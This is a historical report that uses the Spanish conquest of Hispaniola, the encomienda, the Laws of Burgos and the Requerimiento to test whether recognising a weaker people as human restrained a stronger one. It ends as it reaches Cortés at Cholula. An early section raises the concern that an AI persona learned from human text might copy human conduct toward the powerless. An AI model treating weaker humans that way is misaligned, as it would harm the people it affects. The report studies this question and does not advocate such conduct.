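# Conquest of technologically weaker peoples as evidence on restraint across power gaps

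## What the history of conquest is asked to show

From the end of the fifteenth century, European states, companies and settlers conquered peoples across the Americas, Africa, Asia and the Pacific, many of whom had no means of stopping them. The conquerors left an enormous written record, a good part of which concerns what they believed they owed the people they conquered. Historians can therefore compare what a stronger group professed with what it did.

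The two often failed to match, and the Spanish case is an early example. In September 1501 Ferdinand and Isabella wrote instructions for Nicolás de Ovando, the new governor of Hispaniola (now Haiti and the Dominican Republic). In the English text that New York Historical publishes, they told him to make sure that the Indians were well treated and could walk safely through the country, and to punish anyone who robbed or assaulted them. They also told him to require the Indians to work in the gold mines, for whatever wage he thought fair. Ovando did put them to work in the mines. According to a National Humanities Center note on the instructions, his seven-year rule was brutal and the mine labour hastened a rapid fall in population. In 1537 Pope Paul III pronounced the Indians "true men" who must keep their liberty and goods even if they were not Christian, in the wording of Empire and American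 Religion's *Sublimus Deus* (2026). According to the National Library of Medicine's *AD 1537*, Spain's leaders adopted the decree as policy, but the colonists did not follow it.

Spain's rulers held that these people were human, rational and free, yet Spanish colonists worked many of them to death. This raises two questions. Did knowing that the weaker side was human restrain the stronger side at all? Where the stronger side did hold back, how much of that restraint came from something else, such as religious doctrine, law, economic interest, outside pressure or the weaker side's ability to fight?

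Since 2020, writers on AI risk have also turned to conquest, mostly to illustrate what very capable machines might do to people. The comparison also has a more literal side because of how developers build language models. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict a very large body of human text, and predicting it well requires some representation of the people who wrote it and the characters they wrote about. In post-training, developers adjust the model to behave as an assistant, and the character it then presents is its persona. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that post-training selects and refines a persona from those learned in pretraining, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If it is even roughly right, a persona built from human text may copy human conduct towards the weak, so it is important to know what that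 conduct has been.

### Power and recognition

A power gap means a difference in weapons, organisation, numbers or disease resistance so large that the weaker side cannot reliably deter or punish the stronger. In 1776 Adam Smith wrote, in a passage that the Libertarian Institute quotes, that Europeans at the time of the voyages of discovery had such "superiority of force" that they could commit "with impunity every sort of injustice". Breban and Dellemotte, who study Smith's writing on colonies, draw three elements from his account: greed motivated the colonists, the invention of firearms happened to favour Europe, and the love of domination overrode the colonists' sympathy. On this reading, the colonists arrived with ordinary human feelings, which stopped restraining them once nobody could punish them.

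David Hume argued that justice holds only between parties of roughly equal power. Toward creatures too weak to make their resentment felt, the stronger party is bound only by what he called the laws of humanity, which require gentle treatment. If Hume is right, the question is how well those laws protect the weak when justice does not apply.

To compare cases, this report uses "recognised humanity" to mean documented acceptance by the stronger side that the weaker are human beings with reason and, in the Christian cases, souls. The definition requires documents because nobody can now inspect a colonist's state of mind. It leaves open whether such acceptance helps the weaker side, which philosophers dispute.

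In *Humanism*, Manne uses the word for the view that cruelty often comes from a failure to see its victims as human, so that people who recognised a common humanity would find cruelty hard. Manne thinks this view is wrong. Tarasenko-Struc's reply, also titled *Humanism*, separates two claims within it. The Recognition Thesis holds that, other things being equal, if A sees B as a fellow human being, A is for that reason robustly disposed to treat B humanely. The Dehumanization Thesis holds that, other things being equal, if A is robustly disposed not to treat B humanely, this is because A fails to see B as human. Conquest bears mainly on the Recognition Thesis, since the Spanish documents already record the recognition, and only the treatment remains to be checked.

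Manne argues against it by observing that people who do terrible things often resent their victims or want to punish them, and it makes no sense to resent a thing without a mind. Seeing someone as human also means seeing a possible rival, enemy or usurper. Tarasenko-Struc replies that this proves less than it seems to, because a person can hold two views of somebody at once. During an operation, a surgeon may see organs and tissue while never doubting that the patient is human. Tarasenko-Struc also suspects a straw man, since several of the philosophers Manne lists as humanists never held the Recognition Thesis.

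The philosopher David Livingstone Smith (2025) goes further in *Real Dehumanization*. He argues that people who dehumanise others cannot help recognising them as human, and so see them as wholly human and wholly subhuman at the same time. Seeing them as subhuman serves to switch off the inhibitions against violence that seeing them as human would otherwise keep in place. If he is right, a decree calling the Indians true men is weak evidence of what a mine overseer felt, because the overseer could have agreed with it fully and still thought of them as subhuman.

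Direct evidence is scarce on both sides. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of Nazi propaganda, reports little empirical work linking dehumanisation to mass killing. Five experiments by Tage Rai and colleagues, which Tarasenko-Struc summarises, do bear on conquest. They suggested that dehumanising a person makes instrumental violence (violence as a means to some other end) easier, but not violence that the attacker thinks morally deserved. A colonist who works people to death for gold is using them as a means. If the laboratory finding carries over to colonies, which is far from certain, then conquest for profit is the setting in which recognising the victims as human should have helped most. That makes it a fair test of the Recognition Thesis, and perhaps one that favours the thesis.

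### Restraint and lack of motive

Restraint means that the stronger side gives up a gain, or accepts a loss, when it could have done better by harming the weaker side. An invented case shows why the definition requires that the stronger side would have benefited from the harm.

A hypothetical ruler has soldiers with guns, and the people of a hill village have only bows. The village has poor soil and no road, and the ruler leaves it in peace for twenty years. A ruler who cared nothing for the villagers would have done the same, so the peace is not evidence of mercy, though a court chronicler praises it as such. Then a prospector finds silver under the houses. The ruler can clear 100 coins a day by forcing the villagers to mine it without pay, or 60 by hiring them at a wage they would freely accept. Hiring them means giving up 40 coins a day, which indifference to the villagers would not explain.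 If the ruler forces them to work instead, this shows that the village was left in peace because the ruler had no use for it.

Two changes to the story would protect the village without showing that the ruler cares about it. Suppose the villagers can slip away at night and flood the shafts as they go, so forced labour would bring in only 50 coins. Paying wages is then simply good business. Or suppose a distant emperor dismisses any ruler who enslaves villagers. The ruler still gives up the 40 coins, but for fear of losing the post. The ruler's reason matters for judging whether the villagers would still be safe after the ruler had learned to guard the shafts, or after the emperor had died.

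Conquerors seldom left accounts that show both how much they could have gained and how much they took. Historians have to reconstruct the difference from prices, petitions and complaints, and some cases will stay unclear. Peaceful relations with people who owned nothing the stronger side wanted are weak evidence of restraint unless someone shows that the stronger side would have gained by harming them. Cruelty that offered no gain is evidence against restraint.

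### The five questions

Cases as far apart as a Caribbean gold mine and an Australian sheep run need some common measure. These five questions supply one:

1. Did the stronger side recognise the weaker as human? If it did not, any harm that followed is no test of what recognition can do. The answer may also vary within the stronger side, between a queen who signed a decree and a settler who never read it.
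2. What rule protected the weaker? The rule might be a statute, a treaty, a papal decree or a custom. Its wording decides which harms broke the rule and which it allowed. Ferdinand and Isabella forbade assault and required mine labour in the same set of instructions, so an Indian could die of overwork without anyone having disobeyed the part about labour.
3. What did obeying the rule cost? This is the silver under the village. A rule that everyone keeps because keeping it is free has not restrained anybody.
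4. Who enforced it? The instructions of 1501 left Ovando to fix the penalties for abusing Indians, and also to make the Indians work. An official in that position has to act against the purpose of half the job. Outside enforcement, meaning punishment or pressure from a party that is neither the conqueror on the spot nor the conquered, removes that conflict, provided the outsider can learn what is going on and has some reason to care.
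5. What happened? People often answer with a death toll, and a death toll can mislead.

### Why population loss does not measure restraint

Conquered peoples died in at least three ways, and each supports a different conclusion about their conquerors. Soldiers and settlers killed some on purpose. Others died of forced labour, from exhaustion, hunger or the neglect of their own fields. Their masters wanted the work and were indifferent to the deaths, or even sorry to lose the workers. Disease killed a great many people who had never met a European.

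*The Enslaved Indians of the Spanish Caribbean*, the National Humanities Center's collection of early accounts, includes an example of the middle kind. A passage from about 1515 describes Spaniards who were wearing out the Indians in the gold mines and saw their numbers shrink every day. Worried about what the loss would cost them, the Spaniards brought in people from other islands as replacements. They knew the miners were dying and found it more convenient to replace them than to ease the work. This is a clear failure under the definition of restraint, even though the Spaniards did not want the miners dead.

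The three kinds also overlap. Hunger and flight from home weaken people's resistance to infection, as the textbook chapter *The Americas Join the Global Web* explains. The collapse in population also made labour scarce, which gave colonists a stronger motive to enslave the survivors. The chapter estimates that 2 to 4 million Amerindians were enslaved between 1500 and 1800. *Beyond Germs* (2016), a book on North America, makes the stronger claim that scholars have widely exaggerated the effect of disease, and that war, enslavement and the seizure of land helped to cause epidemics and kept populations from recovering afterwards. When someone died of smallpox in a labour camp, both the virus and the conditions in the camp contributed, and no census can show how much of the death was due to each.

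The demographer Massimo Livi Bacci (2003), in *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe*, offers a small model of how conquest takes food and work from a population. It is openly speculative, but the arithmetic is instructive. Suppose 3,000 Spaniards live among 150,000 Taíno, the people of Hispaniola, and each Spaniard eats as much as three Taíno. The Taíno grow what they need and no surplus. It then takes the whole harvest of 9,000 Taíno to feed the Spaniards, and somebody else has to feed those 9,000. Livi Bacci adds the two amounts, 18,000 rations, and divides them by the normal rations of the other 141,000 people:

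(9,000 + 9,000) / 141,000 ≈ 13 per cent

Now the Spaniards send 12,000 men to dig for gold. The miners grow nothing, so the harvest of another 12,000 farmers goes to them, and those farmers need feeding too:

(9,000 + 9,000 + 12,000 + 12,000) / 117,000 ≈ 36 per cent

Livi Bacci calls the first burden serious and the second wholly unbearable. The ratio overstates the hunger, because it includes food that the assigned farmers grew themselves. On the same figures, the food left for the remaining 117,000 people falls about 18 per cent short of what they need. A shortage of that size would still ruin a society without a surplus if it lasted for years.

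The result depends heavily on the size of the population. With 1.5 million Taíno, the same Spaniards and mines absorb about 3 per cent. For New Spain, the colony centred on Mexico, Livi Bacci takes 20,000 Europeans and 3.3 million Indigenous people in 1570. Leaving mines aside, the burden is under 4 per cent, against 13 per cent on Hispaniola, and Mexican farmers did produce a surplus that could cover it. In the model, each Spaniard consumes the same amount in both places. Equally greedy conquerors could therefore starve one people and barely reduce the food supply of another, and a historian who ranked them by the death toll would wrongly infer a difference in conscience.

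The model also shows why estimates of the population before contact are so contentious. Estimates for the whole hemisphere range from 8.4 million to 112.6 million. The higher the starting figure, the steeper the fall, and the more it looks as though only disease could have caused it, since a few thousand colonists could hardly have killed tens of millions directly. A high figure also shrinks the share of food and labour that each colonist took. Someone who assumes a large population has therefore partly cleared the colonists of blame before examining what they did.

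Comparing places gets around part of this difficulty. Livi‐Bacci (2006), in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest*, points out that the Guaraní of Paraguay flourished through repeated epidemics, and that in Peru civil wars caused most of the population loss in the first two decades of Spanish rule. Such differences would be hard to explain by new diseases alone. The starkest case is the Taíno, who were on the verge of extinction before the first smallpox epidemic reached their islands in 1518. Ships could have brought other infections earlier, so disease is not ruled out, but smallpox cannot explain the decline during the preceding quarter of a century of Spanish rule.

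## Hispaniola, 1492 to 1518: free subjects in law, forced labourers in practice

Columbus landed on Hispaniola in December 1492, a quarter of a century before that epidemic. The Taíno lived there in farming and fishing villages under hereditary chiefs, the caciques. Moya Pons (1992), in *The politics of forced Indian labour in La Española 1493–1520*, describes a people with a complex social structure and an elaborate religion, but no metal tools. Columbus left a small garrison and returned in late 1493 with seventeen ships and about 1,500 people, most of them hoping for gold. By then the Taíno had killed most of the garrison, but they could do little against a large force with steel, horses and war dogs. By 1495 Columbus was demanding a tribute in gold from every village within his reach.

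Hardly any gold came in, so Columbus looked for something else to export. In February 1495 a fleet sailed for Spain with about 500 Taíno captives, some 200 of whom died at sea. Ferdinand and Isabella approved the sale of the survivors, then suspended it four days later until theologians and lawyers could advise them whether they could sell these people in good conscience. They were unsure of the grounds for enslavement. Castile already had many African and Muslim slaves, whose humanity nobody denied, and its law allowed the enslavement of captives taken in a just war. Recognising the Taíno as human therefore did not settle whether they could be enslaved.

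On 20 June 1500, after the monarchs had taken five years to decide, Isabella banned the enslavement of the Indians and declared them free subjects of the Crown. In July she ordered that captives in Spain be sent home at the treasury's expense. Fundación Disenso (2025), a think-tank linked to Spain's Vox party, calls this a restitution in the fullest sense. The Crown did pay, but only about twenty people made the journey. But from 1503 the Crown let colonists enslave "Caribs", meaning islanders who ate human flesh and resisted the Spaniards, and a slave raider could apply that name to almost anyone who fought back.

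### Free people under orders to work

Ovando arrived in 1502 with about 2,500 colonists and announced that the Taíno were free. They stopped working in the mines and moved away from the Spaniards. In 1503 Ovando wrote to the monarchs that this liberty was ruining the colony because he could not collect tribute and the Indians were idle and out of reach of Christian teaching. That year his men burned dozens of chiefs to death in the western province of Xaraguá.

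The crown answered in December 1503 by ordering Ovando to compel the Indians to live among the Christians and to put up buildings, grow food and mine gold for them. He was to set a fair daily wage, and the Indians were to work "as free persons", which the order affirmed they were, and not as serfs. The legal difference was real but narrow. A colonist owed the people who worked for him pay and could not buy, sell or bequeath them, but they could not refuse the work.

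Isabella died eleven months later. In a codicil to her will she asked her successors not to let the Indians be harmed in their persons or goods. Martín Acosta, in *Isabel la Católica y su política en defensa de los indígenas*, treats this clause as part of a consistent policy of protection, but the order of 1503 is hard to reconcile with such a policy. Isabella may well have believed that Ovando could force people into gold mines without harming them, but she had little evidence beyond his word, and the Crown took a fifth of the gold.

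### How the encomienda worked

Ovando carried out the order by dividing the population among colonists. A colonist received a cacique and some or all of that cacique's people, and in return was supposed to protect them and teach them the faith. The grant was called an encomienda, and its holder an encomendero. The people remained legally free. The best grants went to royal officials and well-connected settlers, and some went to courtiers in Spain who never saw the island and used agents to manage their grants.

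According to Livi Bacci, about a third of the able-bodied men went to the mines for up to ten months a year. Most of the gold lay in river gravel in the Cibao region, around Concepción and Santiago, and in the south, around Buenaventura. The miners dug and washed the gravel by hand. Those who stayed behind farmed for the Spaniards, carried loads and served in their houses.

The governor could take back a holder's grant, and each new governor or royal commissioner tended to redistribute the Indians to favour his own friends. Livi Bacci reports that encomenderos overworked their people because they feared losing them in the next distribution. Some invented figures illustrate the motive. Suppose a miner who gets enough food and rest brings in 10 pesos a year for twenty years, while one driven to exhaustion brings in 15 pesos a year and dies after three. A holder who is sure of keeping him earns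 200 pesos by treating him well and 45 by working him to death. Now suppose the holder feels the same about the miner but has an even chance of losing the grant at the end of each year. The expected return from good treatment falls to about 20 pesos (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on), while the return from working him to death falls only to about 26 (15 + 7.5 + 3.75).

When a labourer died, a slave owner would have lost the purchase price, but an encomendero had paid nothing for his workers and could hope to replace them while slavers were bringing in captives by the thousand from the Bahamas. Colonists understood the problem. At an official inquiry in 1517, the judge Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón proposed making the grants permanent and requiring holders to live on the island with their wives. Cook (2002), in *Sickness, Starvation, and Death in Early Hispaniola*, calls this solution "not a good one". It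 would certainly have suited the holders, but it rested on the sound premise that a man with a permanent grant has some reason to keep his labourers alive.

The system worked by the colonists' standards. Cárdenas Benítez, in *Las instrucciones de gobierno de frey Nicolas de Ovando*, judges that Spain's colonial venture was a failure when Ovando arrived but a success by the time he left in 1509.

### The counts, and what did the killing

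The Spaniards counted the Taíno in order to distribute them as labourers. There were about 60,000 when the royal treasurer Miguel de Pasamonte landed in 1508. Diego Columbus, the explorer's son and Ovando's successor, distributed fewer than 34,000 in 1510, and the commissioner Rodrigo de Alburquerque distributed little more than 26,000 in 1514. Livi Bacci's *La catastrofe non era un destino* (2005) puts the number at 12,000 in 1518. These counts include only people available for distribution, so they miss those who had fled to the mountains. The 1508 figure comes from Las Casas and is probably the roughest. Even without that figure, the count fell by more than half between 1510 and 1518.

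Smallpox first appears in the records in December 1518. In January 1519 the three Jeronymite friars then governing the island wrote that it had killed almost a third of the Indians and was still killing them. No surviving document describes an epidemic among the Taíno between 1493 and December 1518. Friars, officials and settlers wrote a great deal during those years about why the Indians were dying, and they blamed the mines and the encomienda.

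Livi Bacci largely accepts their accounts and adds a mechanism that they only partly recognised. A population can survive very high mortality if it replaces the dead. Plague struck Europe about half a dozen times in the century after 1348 and killed up to 80 per cent of those who caught it, yet Europe lost no more than about a third of its people. Survivors found land more easily, married younger and had more children. Smallpox should have been easier to recover from, because it leaves its survivors immune. Livi Bacci works through an extreme case in which smallpox infects everyone without immunity, kills half of them, and returns every ten years. After six epidemics, about 200 of every 1,000 people remain, whereas the Taíno came close to extinction in half the time.

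The Taíno population of Hispaniola never began to recover. Husbands were away at the mines for most of the year. In 1514 Alburquerque divided 362 caciques and their people among 498 holders, which split many villages and placed 30 of the caciques outside their home districts. Two of the Spanish towns had only 80 Taíno women for every 100 men, probably because Spaniards had taken the others as concubines and servants. Children under 14 made up about a tenth of the population. Cook's figures for the same census are 733 holders and 25,303 Indians, of whom only 1,592, or 6 per cent, were young children. Either share was too low to keep the population from shrinking.

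The evidence for earlier disease is stronger than the lack of records suggests. In the 1980s a bookseller in Tarragona found copies of letters by Columbus, some of them previously unknown. One letter mentions a Taíno man, one of those Columbus had taken to Spain in 1493 to train as interpreters, whom he put ashore on Hispaniola that November. Columbus remarked that this man had not died of smallpox like the others as the fleet left Cádiz. The ship's doctor, Diego Álvarez Chanca, wrote that five of the seven interpreters had died on the way and that the other two barely escaped. Cook points out that a chain of only three sick people could have kept the virus alive for the two months at sea, and that the interpreter went home to his family with a gift of European clothes. Smallpox was so common in Spain, mostly as a childhood illness, that a chronicler might not have thought it worth mentioning.

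Livi Bacci thinks such a crossing very unlikely, since nearly every adult sailing from the Seville region was already immune and a passenger covered in pustules would have had trouble getting aboard. That is a fair argument about Spanish passengers, but it does not address the interpreters in Cook's account, who had no immunity and whom Columbus wanted on board.

The epidemic of 1518 offers a rough check on Cook's theory. Cook estimates that smallpox usually kills 20 to 60 per cent of patients. If half of the patients died, two thirds of all the Indians must have caught the disease for a third to die. Few of the Indians were children, and anyone who had survived smallpox in 1493 would have been immune. So many deaths among adults suggest that most of the island had never been exposed to the virus. The check is weak because the friars were estimating and many of the Indians on Hispaniola by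 then were captives from elsewhere. It also doesn't cover other diseases, and Cook thinks malaria, dysentery and perhaps typhus may have come with the early fleets.

The people of Hispaniola undoubtedly went hungry. In 1495 Columbus reported that hunger had killed more than two thirds of the people of Cibao. He claimed that they had destroyed their own crops to starve the Spaniards out. Cook doubts this and suspects that Columbus misunderstood the ordinary burning of fields before planting.

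Witnesses at the 1517 inquiry already disagreed about why the Taíno were dying. Vázquez de Ayllón testified that deaths were also occurring in villages without mines and among Taíno women married to Spaniards, who slept in beds, ate well and did no heavy work. If true, this is good evidence that disease was killing them, though he was arguing for the encomienda. The Franciscan Pedro Mexía predicted that 20,000 Indians left free would become 100,000 in twenty years, and that the same number left in encomienda would fall below 2,000. Smallpox arrived in 1518, so nobody can say how much of the later decline supports his prediction. Cook himself concludes that overwork, hunger, bad water, disease and war acted together, which puts him closer to Livi Bacci than the dispute over 1493 suggests.

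### How many people there were to begin with

Modern estimates of the island's population in 1492 run from 60,000 to 8 million. Livi Bacci considers 200,000 to 300,000 most likely, based on crop yields, mine output and the number of caciques, each of whom would have led a village of a few hundred people.

Geneticists have since proposed a much lower number. *A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean* (Fernandes, Sirak and colleagues, 2021) used DNA from ancient skeletons to estimate population size. Distant cousins share long stretches of DNA, and two people are more likely to be distant cousins if their population is small. From the rate of sharing between groups, the paper calculated an effective population of about 3,100 (range 1,530 to 8,150) for Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together. Effective population is the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of sharing.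 The actual population is usually three times as large and can be up to ten times as large, so the upper limit for the two islands is about 82,000. *Haplotype-based inference of recent effective population size in modern and ancient DNA* (Fournier, Tsangalidou and colleagues, 2023) used another method and found roughly similar sizes for one group in south-eastern Hispaniola. The two studies share a senior author and many of the same skeletons, so the second is only a partial check on the first.

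These figures are hard to reconcile with the Spanish lists. The central estimate implies at most 31,000 people on both islands, but Diego Columbus distributed more than that on Hispaniola alone after seventeen years of war, famine and forced labour. This may be because the genetic method averages over about twenty generations, so it would understate a population that had grown quickly just before 1492.

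The number of people who died, and the share of those deaths that disease has to explain, depend heavily on which population figure is right. But a low figure does not help the colonists' case, because under the assumptions of Livi Bacci's food model, 3,000 Spaniards would have eaten three tenths of everything that 30,000 Taíno grew. The dispute also does not affect the lists from 1510 onwards. They show that the governors were counting the population as it collapsed under a labour system they could have changed.

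### The sermon of 1511

The first public challenge came from Dominican friars, who had reached the island in 1510. On the Sunday before Christmas 1511, Antonio de Montesinos preached to the leading colonists of Santo Domingo and told them they were living in mortal sin for their cruelty to the Indians. "Are these not men?" he asked. "Have they not rational souls?" The words come from Las Casas, who wrote them down much later, so they may be partly his own.

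In Las Casas's account, the colonists, led by Diego Columbus, went to the friars' house and demanded a retraction. They complained that Montesinos had insulted the king, who had given them their Indians, but they did not argue that the Indians were not men. The next Sunday Montesinos repeated the charge and added that the friars would no longer hear the confessions of men who held Indians, any more than those of highway robbers. This was a heavy penalty for a believer, and the friars could impose it without a governor or a judge.

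King Ferdinand took the colonists' side. In March 1512 he wrote to Diego Columbus that the grants rested on royal authority and learned advice, and that the friars must keep quiet or come home. The head of their order in Spain also rebuked them. Montesinos then crossed the Atlantic to put his case to the king, and Ferdinand called a committee of theologians and lawyers at Burgos. It found that the Indians were free but that the king could order them to work, as long as the work was bearable and they had rest, wages, and their own houses and land.

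Bartolomé de las Casas was one of the men the sermon condemned. His father had sailed with Columbus in 1493 and had brought him a Taíno boy as a slave, one of the few Isabella sent home in 1500. Las Casas came to Hispaniola with Ovando in 1502, held Indians there, and became a priest. A Dominican refused to hear his confession because he held Indians, but he kept them. He joined the conquest of Cuba as a chaplain, saw Spaniards massacre unarmed villagers at Caonao, and then accepted a new grant of Indians, whom he sent to the mines as the other colonists did. He did not decide that the whole system was unjust and give his Indians up until 1514, when he was preparing a sermon on a biblical passage about offerings taken from the poor. He spent the rest of his life campaigning for the Indians, including in the debate at Valladolid in 1550.

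Las Casas showed restraint in the strict sense, because he gave up a good income that nobody was going to take from him. But he did so twelve years after he began living among the Taíno, even though he had never doubted that they were human. His decision also didn't protect the people he released, because the governor gave them to another colonist, as he had foreseen.

### The Laws of Burgos

Ferdinand issued the committee's conclusions as law on 27 December 1512, in the name of his daughter Juana. According to the preamble, in the English text in Tarpeia's *The Laws of Burgos*, the aim was to bring the chiefs and Indians to a knowledge of the Catholic faith, which earlier ordinances had not achieved. The remedy was to move the Taíno into new villages beside the Spanish estates and burn their old houses so that they would not go back.

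Many of the 35 articles regulated how holders treated their Indians. A holder had to build four large huts and plant a set amount of cassava and other crops for every fifty Indians. He had to supply hammocks, regular meat and a gold peso a year for clothes. His workers were to have forty days' rest after five months of mining. Women more than four months pregnant were not to go to the mines. Nobody was to beat an Indian or call him "dog". No one could hold more than 150 Indians or fewer than 40. Another article obliged holders to keep at least a third of their Indians mining gold, which was about the share already doing so. In July 1513 the Crown added protection for married women and children, and set the Indians' term of service at nine months a year.

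Two inspectors in each town were responsible for enforcing the laws and had to visit the estates and mines twice a year. Diego Columbus and the royal officials chose them from the oldest residents and paid them with extra Indians. The inspectors therefore profited from the forced labour they were policing, and a strict one would have had to punish his neighbours. The laws were the first general ones that Spain made for the treatment of Indigenous people in America, and the Crown continued to legislate against abuses of the encomienda for generations.

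Las Casas returned to Spain in 1515 to argue that the laws had failed. In 1516 the regent, Cardinal Cisneros, sent the Jeronymite friars to find out whether the Indians could live without encomenderos. Most of the colonists who testified the next year called the Indians lazy and incapable of living like Europeans. As a compromise, the friars took Indians away from absentee holders and began to gather them into about thirty villages under their own caciques. Smallpox broke out as people were returning from the mines to settle there, and the friars asked the king for African slaves to replace the dead.

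### The five questions

1. *Were the Taíno recognised as human?* The Crown called them free subjects from 1500 and wanted them baptised, which presupposes souls. Many colonists went further in private life. Of 186 Spaniards who stated where their wives came from in 1514, 65 had married women of the island, according to Livi Bacci. Some of these men presumably held their wives' relatives in encomienda.

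2. *What rule protected them?* The ban of 1500 protected them from sale, and was the most effective of the rules. The order of 1503 and the Laws of Burgos protected them from abuse at work while requiring the work itself.

3. *What did obeying cost?* Giving up the slave trade cost the Crown little once the mines were producing, because the mines needed the same people. Food, rest and shelter would have cost the holders more, though a limit of nine months' service was only a month short of the longest terms already in use. The expensive course was to let the Taíno refuse to work. Ovando tried it for about a year.

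4. *Who enforced it?* Officials and inspectors who held Indians themselves, under a king who was an ocean away and took a share of the gold. The Dominicans were the only enforcers with nothing to gain from the mines, and refusing confession was the only sanction they had.

5. *What happened?* In 1548 the chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo doubted that 500 Taíno were left. Others had disappeared from the count by marrying, fleeing or having children with Spaniards and Africans. Fernandes and colleagues trace about 6 per cent of the ancestry of people in today's Dominican Republic to the island's inhabitants before Columbus.

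## The Requirement and the conquests of Mexico and Peru, 1513 to 1536

In his sermon Montesinos had also asked by what authority the colonists made war on people living peacefully on their own land. According to *Responding to the Requerimiento*, a study of early encounters in Mexico, contemporaries heard this as an attack on the Crown's right to control the Indians and profit from them. Ferdinand asked two lawyers for opinions. In 1513 one of them, Juan López de Palacios Rubios, drafted the Requirement (*Requerimiento*), a declaration for Spanish captains to read to Indians before attacking them.

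The immediate occasion for the Requirement was an expedition to the mainland around Panama under Pedrarias Dávila. *La lucha por la justicia* (Hanke, 1949) describes how the fleet had to wait in Spain while theologians looked for texts that would justify its wars. Martín Fernández de Enciso, who was due to sail with it, lost patience. At a Dominican monastery in Valladolid, he argued to the theologians that God had given the Indies to Spain through the pope, as he had once given Canaan to the Jews. Enciso said that Joshua had called on Jericho to surrender and killed its people when they refused, and that the king of Spain could do the same to the Indians and enslave the prisoners. Hanke points out that the Bible contains no such offer to the Canaanites, but there is no record of anyone at the meeting objecting. The theologians accepted the argument on the condition that Indians who gave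 up their land peacefully could go on living there as the king's vassals.

The Requirement had two purposes from the start. Enciso wanted permission for a war, and the theologians wanted an offer of peace to come first.

### What the Indians were to hear

The Early Caribbean Digital Archive's *What Did El Requerimiento Say?* gives the full text of the Requirement, which opens with the creation of one man and one woman, from whom "you and we" descend. It then says that God put St Peter in charge of all mankind, whatever their law or religion, that the popes inherited this office, and that one pope gave these lands to Ferdinand and Isabella. Listeners could see the papers if they wished. The Requirement also told them that almost everyone else who had received this news had submitted at once and freely become Christian, which anyone who had been on Hispaniola knew was untrue.

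The Requirement then demanded that its listeners accept the Church as ruler of the world and the Spanish monarchs as their own rulers, and let priests preach to them. They could take as much time as they needed to think, and they did not have to convert. If they agreed, they would keep their families and lands "free without servitude" and receive privileges. If they refused, or "maliciously" delayed, the Spaniards would make war on them, enslave them and their children, and take their goods. The captain then declared that "the deaths and losses which shall accrue from this are your fault", and asked a notary to certify that he had said so.

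The Requirement shifts blame to its listeners by treating them as subjects already. If the pope's gift was valid, they had belonged to Castile for about twenty years without knowing it, and refusing to submit was rebellion. The Spaniards would therefore treat them "as … vassals who do not obey". Under this reasoning, defending their country against strangers was a crime.

The terms also gave captains a bad incentive. Indians who accepted were free and could not be sold, but those who refused became lawful slaves. Since Isabella's ban of 1500, capture in a just war had been one of the few legal ways to acquire Indian slaves. A captain therefore lost money if he found a good interpreter and persuaded a village to accept. He also decided whether a delay was malicious.

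### How captains read it

The chronicler Oviedo went ashore near Santa Marta in June 1514 as notary to a party of 300 men. They marched more than two leagues, about eleven kilometres, and found only an empty village. Oviedo told the captain that these Indians did not seem to want to hear the theology of the Requirement. He suggested keeping it until they had one of the Indians in a cage, who could learn it at leisure, and the captain and everyone else laughed.

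Enciso reported that two chiefs in the Cenú region, south of Cartagena, listened to the Requirement and answered it. They agreed that one God ruled heaven and earth, but said that the pope must have been drunk to give away what was not his, and that the king who asked for it must be mad. If the king came to take the land, they would put his head on a stake. Enciso may have invented some of this reply, since *Responding to the Requerimiento* shows in three Mexican cases how freely sixteenth-century writers composed speeches for Indians. Still, the objection is a good one, and Enciso deserves credit for reporting it.

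Many readings had no audience. In a passage that PBS's *All the World is Human* reprints, Hanke lists captains who read the text to trees and empty huts, from the decks of ships, or under their breath outside a sleeping village. Juan de Ayora roped a group of Indians together by the neck and then had it read to them without an interpreter. Oviedo complained that nobody punished or even reprimanded Ayora. In 1516 Oviedo told such stories to Palacios Rubios, who had written the Requirement. Palacios Rubios laughed too, but maintained that the document satisfied a Christian conscience if captains used it as he had intended. Las Casas did not know whether to laugh or cry. He concluded that the document was unjust and absurd, and gave the Indians a just cause for war against the Spaniards.

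In many cases the Requirement probably changed nothing, since the captains would have raided the villages anyway. But it seems to have made one war possible. Pedrarias wanted to attack a chief called Pocorosa, and the war was unpopular. He won support for it by invoking the Requirement and formally declaring the chief and his people rebels who deserved slavery. Las Casas also complained, in the preface to his *Short Account* (1992 edition), that men who had already devastated much of the Indies were pressing the Crown for official licence to continue, so a licence was presumably worth something to them.

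Some evidence points the other way. Ferdinand repeatedly told his captains to give the Indians a real chance to understand, and in 1516 Gaspar de Espinosa reported reading the text while handing out food, drink, caps and shirts, apparently with success. But Hanke found very few cases in which Indians accepted the terms, and in several of those the captain had also been generous or patient, so the gifts may have persuaded them more than the theology did.

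### An attempt to enforce it

Ferdinand's grandson, the emperor Charles V, tried to make the procedure work. An ordinance of November 1526 required every expedition to carry the Requirement and have it read through an interpreter as often as its clergy thought necessary. Each expedition had to take at least two clergymen, and the captain could not make war without their written consent. If they judged his war unjust, he would lose his contract. This gave the decision to make war to men who, at least in principle, had no share in the captives.

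Nuño de Guzmán, president of the high court in Mexico, tested the ordinance in 1529 when he prepared a war against the Chichimecs of the north. Bishop Juan de Zumárraga gave the court nine or ten written reasons why the war was unjust. The court replied that the laws he relied on were suspended. Guzmán left without any friars, and later told the king that friars were the least necessary helpers on an expedition. The court had also been intercepting the bishop's letters, against the emperor's orders. Zumárraga finally got one to Spain through a Basque sailor who hid it in a barrel of oil, as Hanke relates in another chapter of the same book, *The Spanish Struggle for Justice in the Conquest of America* (1988 edition).

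An official inquiry into Guzmán's campaign followed in 1531. It counted in his favour that he had read the Requirement, as the ordinance required, although he had broken the part of the ordinance that might have stopped him. Nearly all the clergy who gave opinions found the war just, because the Indians had ignored the reading and continued to worship idols.

Hernán Cortés, the conqueror of Mexico, read the Requirement to several towns in 1520, and he enslaved and branded captives from those that resisted. He kept his own slaves until he died, but in his will he noted that people still disagreed about whether one could own such slaves in good conscience, and he told his heir to find out and do whatever was right.

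### The killing at Cholula

Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers and 16 horses. He marched inland towards Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Mexica (often called the Aztecs), who were ruled by Moctezuma. On the way he fought and then allied with the Tlaxcalans, an independent people who were enemies of the Mexica. Thousands of Tlaxcalans went with him to Cholula, a city friendly to Moctezuma.

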